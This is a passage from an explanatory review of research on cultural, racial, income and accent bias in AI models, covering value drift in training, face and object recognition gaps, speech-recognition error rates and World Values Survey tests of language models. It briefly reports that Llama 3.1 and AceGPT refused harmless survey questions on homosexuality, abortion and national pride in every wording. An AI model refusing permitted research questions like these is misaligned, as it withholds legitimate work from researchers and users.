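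The last experiment concerns distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues had pairs of teachers with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets: puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, exam questions, and arithmetic problems. None of the questions called for an opinion on the survey topics. They then trained three kinds of student on the answers and tested them on the opinion questions. In every combination, the student of the more Democratic teacher agreed with Democrats more than the other student did, and the same pattern held for education and religion.

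So a developer could remove every opinion from a training set and still pass on the teacher model's leanings. The experiment used teachers with deliberately opposed views, and ordinary teachers may differ less. But distillation is common, and an audit of the training data alone would miss leanings passed on this way.

### Where a language model gets its values

In ordinary post-training, nobody sets the mixture of opinions on purpose. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how the opinions a model expresses change when it is trained on popular public datasets. At intervals during training, they asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

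Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tends to avoid taking sides, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. The change was essentially complete after 9 per cent of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and left the probability of a neutral one unchanged. These shifts matched the slant of the data, since 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. The makers of both datasets intended to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold views on immigration.

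Later training on people's preferences between answers usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the limited drift to standard datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in style and length but express similar values, so a model can learn little about values from comparing them.

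To test this, they generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. With these more sharply contrasting pairs, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way. When the data favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards it. PPO, an older method that penalises drift from the starting model, had almost no effect in either direction. These results agree with Liu and colleagues' finding that DPO strengthens an existing lean more easily than it reverses one.

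*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces the origin of values to an earlier stage, pretraining. It examined reward models, which score answers during post-training so that a language model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model on people's preferences. The researchers asked ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each gave to every word in its vocabulary. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

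The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way. To see whether preference data would erase the difference, the researchers trained reward models from both, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Closing it took roughly 100,000 preferences, and even with that many, Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from the other two.

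The two studies can both be right. Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions on political topics in models that write answers, and left the effects of pretraining for later work. Christian and colleagues measured preferences for single words in models that give scores. Both found that ordinary preference data influences values only weakly, and they differ mainly in which earlier training stage they examined. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could easily determine what a model says about immigration without changing its preference for the word "freedom".

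Christian and colleagues' results suggest that SFT does not erase everything a model learned before, because the difference between Llama and Gemma was also present in the versions that had been through post-training. But their experiment compares whole models, which differ in size and design as well as in pretraining data, so it cannot show which texts made Gemma prefer "love". To find out, researchers would have to pretrain one language model on two different collections of text and then give both versions the same SFT. Pouget and colleagues did something similar with images. A model that had spent five sixths of its training on English captions remained about 3 points behind on landmarks after switching to global data.

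### Training on one country's survey answers

Developers who find that a model misrepresents a country might train it on survey answers from that country. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. They told models to answer as 63 kinds of person, defined by country, sex, age and education, and asked each one 100 times how important God is in their life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The countries were the United States, China and Slovakia, which replaced Poland because the survey's latest wave did not include Poland.

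The researchers measured the distance between a model's answers and those of people in the same category. The distance is 0 if the two distributions of answers are identical, and 1 if all the people answer 1 and the model always answers 10. For Bielik, a Polish model, the five categories with the largest distances were all American. The researchers trained Bielik for 14 minutes on 1,180 examples of the most common answers in those five categories to questions unrelated to religion. The distance for the five categories then fell by an average of 16.8 per cent.

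The training also moved Bielik further from some groups it had not targeted. The distance fell by 10.4 per cent for Slovaks but rose by 50.2 per cent for Chinese categories, and the five worst categories were now all Chinese people over 50. The average for everyone outside the five target groups barely changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the shift. The 50.2 per cent rise somewhat overstates the damage, because Bielik had started out closest to the Chinese answers. Its average distance from them rose from 0.17 to 0.25, still below the 0.29 for Americans before the training.

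Czolgowski and Iyasele believe that Bielik learned how particular groups of Americans answer surveys and applied this to questions about religion. A simpler explanation is that it learned to give higher numbers. Americans and Slovaks average between 6 and 7 on the question about God, while the Chinese average is 2.8, so higher numbers for everyone would improve the results for the first two countries and worsen them for the third.

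Their other experiment supports the more ordinary explanation. They trained Qwen on the answers of five Chinese groups. This should have lowered its estimates of religiosity, but its estimates for the group it had misjudged most rose. The gap between the model's answers and the real ones grew for four of the five groups, while the results for Americans improved by 13.5 per cent. The researchers suspect that the model's small size and earlier post-training caused this. The experiment used only one test question and three countries, so it cannot separate these explanations. A simple first step would be to add a second question on which Chinese people give high numbers and Americans give low ones.

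## Tests of finished systems across countries, incomes, accents and languages

Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial system, and the company selling it often doesn't disclose the training data. But outsiders can give the finished system the same task for different groups of people and compare the error rates. Such a test measures a performance gap directly but doesn't show what caused it. One group's photographs may be darker, its recordings noisier or its questions harder, and developers may have put more post-training into some languages than others. The most useful tests rule out at least one of these explanations.

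### Faces from six parliaments

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected new photographs because the usual test sets contained few darker-skinned women. One set, IJB-A, had 22 among its 500 people (4.4 per cent), so misjudging a third of them would raise a program's overall error rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. The new photographs were portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers classed the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. The table gives the percentage of each group that each program mislabelled in the spring of 2017.

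| Group | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 12.1 | 10.0 |

A company that published only the last row could have presented any of the three as a fairly accurate product.

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones, which might have explained the result. But the researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistently lit and showed people of many skin types. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women in this subset and nobody else. The subset included only 91 lighter-skinned people, but a gap of that size is hard to put down to chance.

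Dark skin alone doesn't explain the errors either, since Face++ mislabelled hardly any darker-skinned men. *Gender Shades* suggests that skin colour may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were scarce in the training data. This is plausible, but the researchers could not check it because the companies' documentation did not describe the training data. They had included Face++ partly because earlier work had found that face recognition systems from Asia do better on Asian faces. They could not tell whether this was true of Face++ because the test included no Asian parliament.

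### Stoves and sofas around the world

In 2019, DeVries, Misra and colleagues used the Dollar Street photographs to run the same kind of test on household objects in *Does object recognition work for everyone?*. Differences in accuracy between regions were as high as 20 per cent, according to *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024).

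Richards and colleagues tested whether better models had fixed this. They measured the accuracy of 98 image models, from older networks to some trained on 2 billion pictures, on ImageNet, Dollar Street and several harder variants of ImageNet that use sketches, artistic renditions or objects in odd positions. They then fitted a straight line to each test's scores against the ImageNet scores. For each point that models gained on ImageNet, they gained about 1.44 points on the harder variants but only 0.53 on Dollar Street.

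The ratio of those two slopes is 2.7. Across the individual tests it ranged from 2.2 to 2.8, and the researchers summarise this as progress 2.5 times as fast on standard benchmarks as on global photographs. They sometimes describe this as a comparison with ImageNet itself, which is not quite right. Accuracy on the global photographs rose 0.53 points for each point gained on ImageNet, so progress on ImageNet was about 1.9 times as fast. Either way, someone who followed the standard scores would have greatly overestimated how much the models were improving at recognising things in people's homes.

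Their other main finding is that the gap between regions more than tripled. On Dollar Street, accuracy was higher for European homes than for African homes, by 5.4 points among the weakest models and 19.1 points among the strongest. Weak models have less room for a large gap, so some widening was likely. Accuracy improved in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe.

The tripling does not hold for GeoDE, the other global collection, where the regions improved at similar rates and a model's ImageNet score did not predict the size of its gap. Older networks had an average gap of 5.0 points, the best CLIP model (CLIP models match pictures with captions) had 6.5, and DINOv2, a medium-sized model with automatically curated training data, had 2.5. GeoDE is also a much easier test, as the scores of Pouget and colleagues' models showed.

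Ordinary people photographed and labelled their own belongings for both collections, and Richards and colleagues cite earlier checks that found consistent image quality across regions. The answer options are a more likely problem, because every model had to choose from ImageNet's 1,000 categories and the researchers decided which ones matched each household object. Where those categories fit European kitchens better than kitchens elsewhere, the test counts the poor fit as the model's error.

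A small retraining experiment suggests that the answer options matter. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model on some of the Dollar Street photographs. Accuracy on the rest rose from 23 to 77 per cent, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Much of this must come from learning the test's own categories. But the gap also fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 on GeoDE, which the model had not trained on. Since the earlier layers stayed the same, the model must already have represented these objects well enough to tell many of them apart, and the fault lay largely in how it turned that representation into a name. Adding parameters, or pictures without regard to where they came from, did not shrink the gap.

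### Rich and poor homes

Region and income overlap on Dollar Street because most of the poorest homes are in poor countries. Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition*. They gave about 1,200 Dollar Street pictures of bedrooms, kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms to three older networks that name the kind of place in a picture. The networks got 21 to 33 per cent right, compared with 53 to 55 per cent on the test set that came with their training data.

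The networks did better on higher-income homes. After allowing for income, the odds of a correct answer in the least developed countries were still less than a tenth of those in the most developed ones.

Greene and colleagues also found that a network's five most likely labels included a word such as "slum", "ruin" or "jail cell" for 28 per cent of the pictures, and more often for poorer families. The most accurate network was right 50 per cent more often than the least accurate one but produced these labels just as frequently. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that people in poor homes were still getting insulting labels just as often.

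Because poor families may own worse cameras, Greene and colleagues also tested the networks on more than 100,000 pictures from the rental site Airbnb, where hosts everywhere have a reason to take good photographs. The insulting labels were again more common in less developed countries. The networks' confidence differed less, and only the least developed countries differed clearly from the most developed. The Airbnb pictures had no labels recording what they showed, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. The three networks are designs from the 2010s, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

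### Thirty-five errors in a hundred words

Speech researchers measure errors with the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person spoke. In 2020 Koenecke, Nam and colleagues used interviews with Black and white speakers to test speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a review of 1,901 AI incidents, classes this gap as a risk that the companies did not disclose before or after the study.

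The gap was just as large on phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, so differences in topic or grammar did not explain it. The researchers therefore traced it to the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that connects sounds with speech, rather than the part that predicts which words are likely to follow each other.

Grammar, as well as pronunciation, can cause recognition errors. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines two regular features of the dialect, using five recognisers and 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. Speakers may shorten a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'", and they may leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". A missing "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while errors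 from a shortened ending were mostly confined to that word. When both occurred together, their effects added rather than multiplied, although the study could not rule out a moderate interaction.

Larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the damage from either feature, which is a reason to doubt that size alone will solve the problem. The results also suggest a more specific goal for developers than collecting "more Black speakers", which is to collect recordings in which people drop "is". Data is certainly scarce, since African American English makes up at most 0.18 per cent of the documents in open pretraining collections, according to research that Mojarad and Tang cite. But balancing the data may not be enough. They also cite a recogniser for Irish that was trained on equal amounts of each dialect and still handled some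 dialects better than others.

### Did the speech gap close?

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available speech recognisers on 26,470 recordings of Americans who all read from the same set of sentences. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a Chinese model, had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but it still got 8.5 per cent of their words wrong, compared with 2.8 per cent of white speakers' words.

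That gap of 5.7 percentage points is about a third of the one in 2020, but the ratio is larger, at 3.0 instead of 1.8. Speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than an interview, so the two studies don't establish a trend. They do show that a single figure for the gap can mislead. Wav2Vec2, an older recogniser, has the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups of the nine models, yet it got 41.6 per cent of Black speakers' words wrong. A Black user gets a far better transcript from the Qwen model, despite its larger relative gap.

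Only OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had no statistically clear gap between Black and white speakers, with error rates of 10.3 and 9.4 per cent respectively. The rates were close mainly because Whisper did badly for both groups. Its error rate for white speakers was more than three times Qwen's, and its lowest rate for any ethnic group was only about 3.3 per cent. Ginjala and colleagues call the result a genuine narrowing, which seems generous.

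The large version of Whisper did worse on Indian accents than the smaller versions. On 511 recordings, the small version had an error rate of 17.6 per cent, the medium version 13.2 and the large version 19.0. About half of the large version's errors were words that nobody had said. It turned the end of a sentence about growing sea monkeys into "go and see what happens", and it transcribed a remark about an unpopular officer as "the 1st day of" repeated over and over. It rarely added words to American or Canadian speech. The large version had the lowest overall error rate of the three, so a buyer who looked only at that rate would have chosen the worst version for users with Indian accents.

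Test recordings are usually fairly clean, and background noise can widen the gap between accents. With moderate noise, Qwen's error rate rose from 7.8 to 11.3 per cent for Indian accents but fell slightly, from 4.6 to 3.9 per cent, for Canadian accents. Very heavy distortion usually narrowed the gap, because the models then did badly on every accent.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, looked for a trend over time by running 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

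The gap shrank significantly on only two of the eight sets. In one, the best model for Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap grew again with each of the last few releases and returned to its average for the whole period.

Progress was also more uneven for the less common accents. When a system did worse than an earlier one, the loss was on average larger for the minority accent in all eight sets, and clearly larger in six. In the most extreme case, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model for the accent of people who speak Nkore, a Ugandan language. But Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, not to be the best recogniser of English, and someone who needed English transcripts would have picked another program. Progress might look more even in a series of the best English recogniser from each year. The gaps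 also look larger than they would for a typical minority accent because the comparison uses the accent with the worst results out of up to 22.

Such setbacks can easily go unnoticed because of what Suresh and Guttag call evaluation bias. Metzger and colleagues found 61 evaluations on English speech in the developers' own technical reports, and only 12 of the evaluations took different accents into account.

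Speech recognition can also favour the accents of some rich English-speaking countries over those of others. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites tests in which Whisper transcribed North American accents more accurately than British or Australian ones. Britain and Australia are both rich and not short of recordings, so wealth does not fully explain the difference.

### When the model hears the speaker

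Newer models take in speech directly and answer it, so a speaker's accent can affect the answer as well as the transcript. The effects on answers found so far are smaller and less consistent than the gaps in transcription accuracy.

Accent hardly affects how well models answer exam-style questions. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge. One version of Voxtral, a model from the French company Mistral, answered about 50.5 per cent correctly when the voices were American, 49 per cent when they were British and 50 per cent when they were Indian. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its score by 1.5 to 5.75 points, depending on the voice. A model this sensitive to the order of the options can easily show a gap of a point or two between accents even when accent has no real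 effect. Across the nine models, the language of the question affected scores much more than the speaker's accent or sex.

Accent can affect a model's answers more when the task is open-ended. *VIBE* (2026), a test that uses recordings of real speakers, reports that models' answers differed most between accents when people asked for advice, with an average bias score of 8.25, and least when the models reviewed job candidates, with a score of 1.97. The low score for job candidates is only mildly reassuring, since a small difference can decide who gets an interview. The models ranked similarly by bias on a second set of recordings with 24 speakers, so the differences between them probably come from the models rather than the particular speakers.

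*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that three models gave to speakers with six accents. The models were about equally polite to everyone, but their advice differed in helpfulness. When another AI model judged pairs of answers for respectfulness, 88 per cent of the comparisons ended in a tie. LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful answers to southern British speakers and its least helpful to Eastern Europeans, a difference of 0.59 points on the judge's scale. The spread across accents for the stronger Qwen3-Omni was 0.14 points. When the judge picked the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed significantly from standard American English. Human raters saw the disadvantage of Eastern European speakers more clearly, so an automatic judge may miss part of the effect.

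All these studies compare different voices, which can also differ in pitch, speed and recording quality. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing one recording of a native English speaker with pictures of different people and asking models to assess the speech. Most of the commercial models reported a foreign accent when the face was Asian, even though the audio was the same. In Korean, the same models rated speakers as more competent whatever face they were shown, with the largest increase for white and Black faces. The models therefore do not always favour the local majority.

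An accent can also improve a model's answers. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of knowledge about Asian cultures, asked questions in synthetic speech, once in standard English and once in the accent of a particular country. Qwen did better with the local accent for six countries and Gemini for five. Qwen's largest reported gains were 3.6 points with a Japanese accent and 2.8 with an Indonesian one. The researchers suggest that accented English and local topics occur together in the training data, so the accent gives the model a hint about what the question means.

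If they are right, a voice assistant could use a speaker's accent to choose which country's breakfast to suggest, but this would have the same problems as guessing the country from a name or a spelling. The gains are small and appear in only some of the countries, so the test is worth repeating with other questions before anyone builds a product on the result.

### Languages that a model is supposed to support

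Developers often publish lists of the languages a model supports, but these lists are a poor guide to how well it handles each one. *AfriVox* tested models that transcribe or translate speech on 20 African languages, on African-accented French and Arabic, and on more than 100 African accents of English. It found large differences in accuracy between officially supported languages. The models had particular trouble with unscripted speech, which is how most people talk to an assistant. Some models, including Gemini, did better than expected at translation.

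The same project showed that a developer can reduce some of these errors without building a new model. The researchers trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-Omni, further on three Nigerian languages and cut its word error rate by up to 54 per cent. A cut of that size would lower an error rate of 50 per cent to 23 per cent. Retraining experiments like this one give better evidence about the cause of the errors than a test alone. The result suggests that a good part of the problem for these three languages was a lack of suitable training speech.

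## Value questionnaires put to language models

A question such as how important God is in a person's life has no correct answer, so researchers can't check a model's response the way they check a transcript against what the speaker said. They usually give the model questions from the World Values Survey and see which country's answers are closest to its own.

### Ten questions and two axes

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used answers to ten of the survey's questions to draw a well-known map of countries. The questions ask people how happy they are, whether most people can be trusted, whether more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is to them, whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, how proud they are of their nationality, what their country's main aims should be, and what children should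 learn at home.

The axes come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the ten answers that best capture how people differ. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners, gender equality and care for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular values, which go with more acceptance of divorce and abortion. A country's position is the average of its people's scores. The two axes capture only 39 per cent of the variation in people's answers, so a model can be close to a country on the map even if many of its answers differ from those of the country's people.

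### Closest to the United States, farthest from Jordan

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, went beyond the ten questions and compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables from the survey. They sampled 1,000 answers from the model for each question. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. It was farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT tended to match a nation's answers less well the greater that distance was (a correlation of −0.70).

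The model also resembled people from WEIRD societies on a test of thinking style. When asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, people from these societies tend to pick hair and beard, which are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pick shampoo and hair, which are used together. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. On some of the main patterns in the survey data, however, GPT was unlike any human population.

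Atari and colleagues think the training data are the most likely reason GPT's answers match some countries better than others. The match was closer for richer countries (a correlation of 0.85) and for countries where a larger share of people use the internet (0.69). Rich countries also tend to be more connected and closer to American culture, so these correlations can't show that the amount of text a country puts online is responsible.

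Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five versions of GPT, released between 2020 and 2024, on the map beside 107 countries and territories. They told each model that it was "an average human being" and, for all but the oldest, averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction. All five models leaned towards self-expression. Their positions on the traditional-secular axis varied more and showed no trend over time. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 map units away) and farthest from Jordan (4.10).

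The method may exaggerate a model's cultural lean. Tao and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so each model nearly always gave its most likely answer, whereas a country's position is an average of many people's differing answers. This cannot fully explain the lean, because Atari and colleagues sampled many answers and still found GPT closest to the United States.

### Naming a country or changing the language

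Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. This brought GPT-4o's answers closer to people's real answers in 71 per cent of countries and territories, but moved them much further away in some of the others.

| GPT-4o's distance from | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
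| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

GPT-4o's answers were close to Finnish values by default, but less close when it was asked to answer as a Finnish person. The default closeness is therefore poor evidence that the model contains much information about Finns.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a larger study, also varied the language of the prompt. It put 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Geert Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models in 11 languages. First-language speakers corrected the translations. Naming a country brought the answers closer to those of its people, and did so more than asking in their language. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt. The answers remained skewed towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever the prompt and wherever the model was developed.

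The same study found that the models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance. This makes their similarity to particular countries harder to interpret, because a model that often picks the middle option will be close to any country whose average is near the middle, even if it learned nothing specific from that country's texts.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that write a language well also reproduce its speakers' opinions, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They didn't name a country in their prompts, since users rarely do. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the replies. After another model sorted the replies into for and against, they correlated the share in favour of each topic with the share in real surveys.

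Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this pattern was clear only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched worse. Each family had only three models, so one odd result could reverse a trend. But Rystrøm and colleagues later added a third family, OLMo, and its results were also inconsistent.

The best matches between a model and a country reached a correlation of about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. By this measure, Danes and Americans resemble each other more than any of the models resembles either. Much of the shortfall was noise, as the models often contradicted themselves when the researchers repeated a topic. A model's consistency predicted its match better than its language skills did.

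In Dutch, five of the six original models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion. Three models favored American over local opinion in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. The Dutch result seems inconsistent with the two earlier studies, in which models' answers were close to those of people in the Netherlands. One possible reason is that those studies mostly asked for the model's own answer, while Rystrøm and colleagues asked it to make up answers from a group of people.

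### A different questionnaire, a different neighbour

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) used only Hofstede's questionnaire to compare eight models with six countries. When no country was named, five models were closest to the United States. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, although on Tao and colleagues' map GPT-4 had been close to Australia and New Zealand and farthest from Jordan. DeepSeek's two models, though Chinese, were farthest from China. When Luther and Brown told the models to answer as French people, all eight were closer to the United States than to France.

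The scoring helps explain how a model can change neighbours so easily. Hofstede's score for individualism, for example, is

35 × (m4 − m1) + 35 × (m9 − m6) + a constant

where m4 is the average answer to question 4, and so on. If a model's average answer to question 4 rises by half a point, its score rises by 17.5. Luther and Brown count a model as strongly aligned with a country when the gap averages less than 15 points per scale. They also report that one or two questions account for most of the differences between models on each scale. GPT-4's Iranian values may therefore come down to a handful of answers about bosses, rules and free time.

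### How much of a position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure how far anyone can trust a model's place on the map. They put the ten questions to 12 models. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(spread between runs + spread between wordings) ÷ spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average. The spread between runs comes from asking a question ten times in the same words. The spread between wordings comes from using 30 versions of the instruction, in a neutral, friendly or blunt tone. The spread between models is calculated from the 12 models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

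GPT-4o's answers on abortion, on a scale from 1 to 10, had a spread of 1.03 between runs and 0.98 between wordings. Together these come to 2.01, which is 1.38 times the spread of 1.46 between models. This ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Larger models were not necessarily more stable, since the ratio exceeded 1 on six questions for GPT-4o and on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in Tao and colleagues' study. At the other extreme, one small Qwen model moved by 0.11.

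Llama 3.1 refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, did the same with the question on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad left both models off the map. They point out that safety training makes models avoid contested subjects, where countries differ most.

The count of 49 is somewhat high because adding the two kinds of noise assumes that they always push in the same direction. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives GPT-4o's abortion answers a ratio of 0.97. With that method, about 37 cases in Nguyen and Ahmad's figures are still above 1, nearly a third of the total.

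The ratio also compares models with each other, not with countries. If all 12 models gave almost the same Western answer, the spread between them would be tiny and the ratio high, even though all of them were far from Jordan. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that one model is more Dutch than another, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the models as a group lean towards the West.

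As in the earlier work, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expression half of the map. Newer models seem to be there too. Tunguz, an investor who summarised The Economist's test of 25 models, reports that most were in that half but surprisingly far apart. Two DeepSeek models were at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis. It is hard to know how meaningful these distances are without a measure of noise for each model.

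### Do the training data explain the cluster?

Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data is the cause. If it were, they argue, models built for Arabic or Chinese speakers should move towards Arab countries or China. But the three Chinese Qwen models stayed in the self-expression half. AceGPT could not be placed because of its refusals. When they filled in its missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, only as an illustration, the model was nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe.

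These models are a weak test of the idea because none of them was trained only on text from the culture it serves. AceGPT's developers took Llama 2, an American model pretrained mostly on English, and trained it further on Arabic. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that Qwen's training data focused on Chinese and English. A Western lean in either model could therefore still come from its training data. Even Arabic text can carry Western preferences, as Naous and colleagues found with Arabic Wikipedia.

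AceGPT's illustrative position also supports Nguyen and Ahmad's argument less than they suggest. It scores 0.5 on the horizontal axis, lower on self-expression than any of the ten models they placed, which averaged 2.97. On that axis, the Arabic model did move away from the Western cluster. This is weak evidence, though, because AceGPT gave a usable answer to only four of 30 wordings of the question about God, and its answers about homosexuality and abortion varied widely.

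Every question was in English, including those to Qwen and AceGPT. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that answers in Arabic or Chinese might differ, and they leave open whether the cluster would still appear with another language or questionnaire. *LLMs and Cultural Values* had already changed both and still found a bias towards a few rich countries. So English prompts alone don't explain the cluster, although Luther and Brown's Iranian results show that it is not universal.

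Tao and colleagues offered three possible causes for the cluster: the English prompts, skewed training text, and the values of an American development team. Nguyen and Ahmad write that they attributed it to the composition of the training data. The second and third causes are very hard to tell apart from outside the company, particularly since a modest amount of post-training can change the opinions a model expresses. A Chinese company that pretrains on much of the same web text and post-trains on answers from American models could produce the same cluster through either step.

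### Metaphors for time and death

People rarely ask an assistant survey questions, such as how it would rate its national pride from 1 to 4. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary use, so it matters whether the lean toward American values also appears in what a model writes.

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had one of Google's Gemini models complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." about time, death, success, family and freedom. For each topic, they asked for 20 metaphors from each of five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil) and 20 from no particular culture, making 600 in total, all in English. They then used another model to turn each metaphor into a list of numbers, and measured which country's metaphors were most similar to those from no particular culture.

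For both time and death, the default was closer to the American metaphors than to the Indian or Brazilian ones. For death, it was also closer to the American metaphors than to the Chinese ones. Family showed no clear difference. For success, the default was closer to the Japanese metaphors than to the American ones. For freedom, it was closer to the Brazilian metaphors than to the American ones, and closer to the American ones than to the Indian ones.

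The exceptions are also the weakest results. Chang and colleagues made 20 comparisons, so one or two could easily be as strong as the results for success and freedom by chance. The results for time and death are much stronger, and all point towards the United States.

Even so, a metaphor may count as "closer to America" partly because it is less obviously from somewhere else. In 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, a clay pot breaks and the air inside it rejoins the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. Most of the Chinese ones describe a fallen leaf returning to its roots. A metaphor written with no culture named would be far from such uniform sets even if it had nothing American about it. The repetition is also a problem in itself, because a writer who asks for an Indian view of death gets the same image almost every time. For several concepts, the model's metaphors were less varied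 when a culture was named than when none was.

The study used one model and did not also give it the survey questions. It offers some support for a Western default in writing, but can't show that a model's place on the map predicts its metaphors.

### Is closeness to Western values a fault?

The survey asks whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91 per cent of respondents in New Zealand but only 23 per cent in Tajikistan. A model that matched the answers from Tajikistan would be more representative of that country, but few people would consider it an improvement.

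Zhou and colleagues tried to measure this tension. They collected survey answers from five models and had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM vote on whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of a regional charter. They conclude that models further from Western values were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judges counted as violations, with the models ordered from most to least Western.

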